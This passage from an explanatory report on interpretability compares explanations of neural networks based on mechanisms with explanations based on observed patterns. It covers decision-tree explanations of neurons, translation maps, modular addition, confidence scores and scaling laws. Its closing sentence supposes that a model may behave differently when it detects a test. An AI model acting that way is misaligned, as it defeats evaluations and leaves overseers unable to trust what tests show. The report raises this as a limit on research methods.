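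| Wrong about which neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |

Comparing only outputs would favour the simple lists, although the decision trees describe the neurons better. Even the trees often fail the test, partly because a mistake about any of the 34 neurons counts as a failure.

The results also depend on the translation maps. To replace the second step reliably, the researchers had to set active neurons to 2, although they counted any value above 0.5 as active. Without this boost, using the decision trees changed the final answer for up to 24.9% of formulas. In a second network, which does modular addition, an explanation matched perfectly when they treated intermediate values with the same later effects as equal, but failed on every input when they rounded the values to one decimal place. A claim that an explanation satisfies the axioms therefore has to state when two internal states count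 as the same.

### When a pattern is enough

Pattern-based analysis can still be a good choice for ordinary use, because it usually takes much less computation. A model produces its confidence as part of a normal run, while counterfactual simulation with *k* prompts needs about *k* times as many runs, after a search that used 10,000 pairs of prompts per task. Huang and colleagues skipped counterfactual simulation for a model with 70 billion parameters because of the computation required, but could still measure confidence, which scored 0.898 on familiar RAVEL prompts. Anchors need only a model's outputs, so they work even when only the developer can see the weights.

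Patterns across many models can also predict a great deal. Scaling laws, which are curves fitted to earlier training runs, predict a new model's average error on text fairly accurately from its size and the computing power used to train it. Biderman and colleagues note that laboratories use these predictions to plan training and to notice when a run is going wrong. They also stress that a curve can predict well without explaining why training produces that result.

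When inputs will stay close to those already tested, a pattern with a measured failure rate is often a better choice than a mechanism. A mechanism is more useful when the inputs will change, or when failures are too rare to sample, as in the estimates for wide random networks. It can also help when few errors are known. The last-word probe needed examples of wrong answers for training, whereas counterfactual simulation needed only prompts that the model answered correctly.

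Studying mechanisms and studying behaviour both depend on test inputs that represent ordinary use. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a mechanism or pattern found in tests may not hold outside them.
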